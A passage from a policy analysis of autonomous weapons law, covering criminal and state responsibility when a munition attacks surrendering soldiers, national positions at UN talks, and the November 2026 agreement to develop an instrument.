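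| She knew there was some risk, but hoped nobody would surrender | Disputed, because courts differ on recklessness |
| She did not know, because nobody had tested the weapon on surrendering soldiers | Probably no war crime, though she or others may have failed to take precautions |
| Careful tests had given no hint of the fault | Probably no war crime, and perhaps no violation at all |

This creates a bad incentive, because the less an army finds out about its weapon, the harder it is to prove that anyone knew what the weapon would do.

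The rules on command responsibility do not easily cover harm done by autonomous weapons. A commander can be guilty if she should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing to stop them. But a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so there may have been no crime for her to prevent.

A state's responsibility does not generally depend on anyone's criminal intent. If its forces violate the law of war, it may owe compensation, though the victims often have no court in which to claim it. But an honest mistake made after taking every feasible precaution may not be a violation.

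Courts do not convict soldiers for honest mistakes, but a soldier who sees a man surrender and shoots him anyway is guilty of a war crime. When a machine records the raised hands and fires, there may be nobody who both knew about the surrender and decided to attack.

Investigators would need records of what the sensors detected, which profile the software applied and what the commander had been told, so the removal of "traceability" and "explainability" from the final text is a loss. Without such records, an army may be unable to tell whether the munition mistook the man for an attacker or never checked for surrender. Records would also make an incident useful even if nobody was guilty, because the next commander could no longer claim not to know that the munition could fail in this way.

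If a treaty clearly prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, a commander would break it by activating one, whatever the software did afterwards. A court would not have to decide whether she could have foreseen one misreading among thousands. States that joined the treaty would still need to make the breach a crime in their own law, as the Mine Ban Treaty requires for mines.

### The case against new rules

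Russia opposes additional restrictions. At the September meeting, its delegate said that existing law applies fully and that he had heard no convincing argument for preventive bans. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

The claim that existing law is enough is partly right, because the law already forbids attacking a deaf civilian or a man who has surrendered, whatever weapon an army uses. But lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins and which judgements a person has to make, so two commanders could read the same rules and reach opposite conclusions about the munitions in the valley. Austria similarly warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The ICRC argues that with specific limits, designers and users would know what is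 allowed before anyone is killed.

The argument from precision is stronger, at least against the ban on targeting people. Heller and Arkin both think that a machine without fear could wait longer and make fewer mistakes than a soldier. If that is true for surrendering infantry, some of them would die because of a ban. Nobody has yet published a comparison in realistic conditions that shows it. The ICRC would rather ban the weapons early than find out on the battlefield that Heller and Arkin were wrong. The argument also doesn't count against most of the ICRC's other limits, because an accurate weapon could still attack tanks, radars and warships.

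India told the meeting that rules should not impede legitimate development or stigmatise new technology, and that states face different security conditions. The removal of "design and development" from the final text fits with its concern about development. But several of the failures in this report begin at the design stage, for instance when training data contain too few people on crutches. The commander who later receives the weapon may have no means of fixing this.

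Türkiye went further than either of them on the status of the text. According to another United Nations transcript, it said for the record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It did not reject further work on an instrument, and asked for several more years, more sessions each year, and specialist subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. These exchanges could be valuable, especially if they included failed tests. They are less useful as a substitute for rules, because armies with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them.

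Supporters of a treaty had grown impatient with discussion. Austria argued that more of it would solve none of the outstanding issues. Panama suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if it was not going to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted negotiations but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. That could be a sensible approach, with bans in the treaty and technical testing standards in a document that states could update more easily.

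### The November compromise

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. That is a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued shortly before the review conference, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

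The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, says that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that backed a protocol or were willing to accept one.

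Part of the dispute was over the word "negotiate". Some delegations objected to it, so the conference settled on "develop", its president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between.

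Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating a treaty at once, and repeated its call for bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people.

Both reactions are fair. The group's previous mandate covered only "elements of an instrument", and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the starting text has lost several safeguards since December 2025, and the governments that wanted them out can still block their return.

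Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, which can pass a resolution by majority vote. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Those states could try to write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the mine ban did. They could then adopt the ICRC's limits without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind either country only if it joined. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned the September meeting against moving the talks. It said that splitting the discussion between forums could deepen divisions, and that the strength of multilateralism lies in bringing all states together, including those with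 different security interests.
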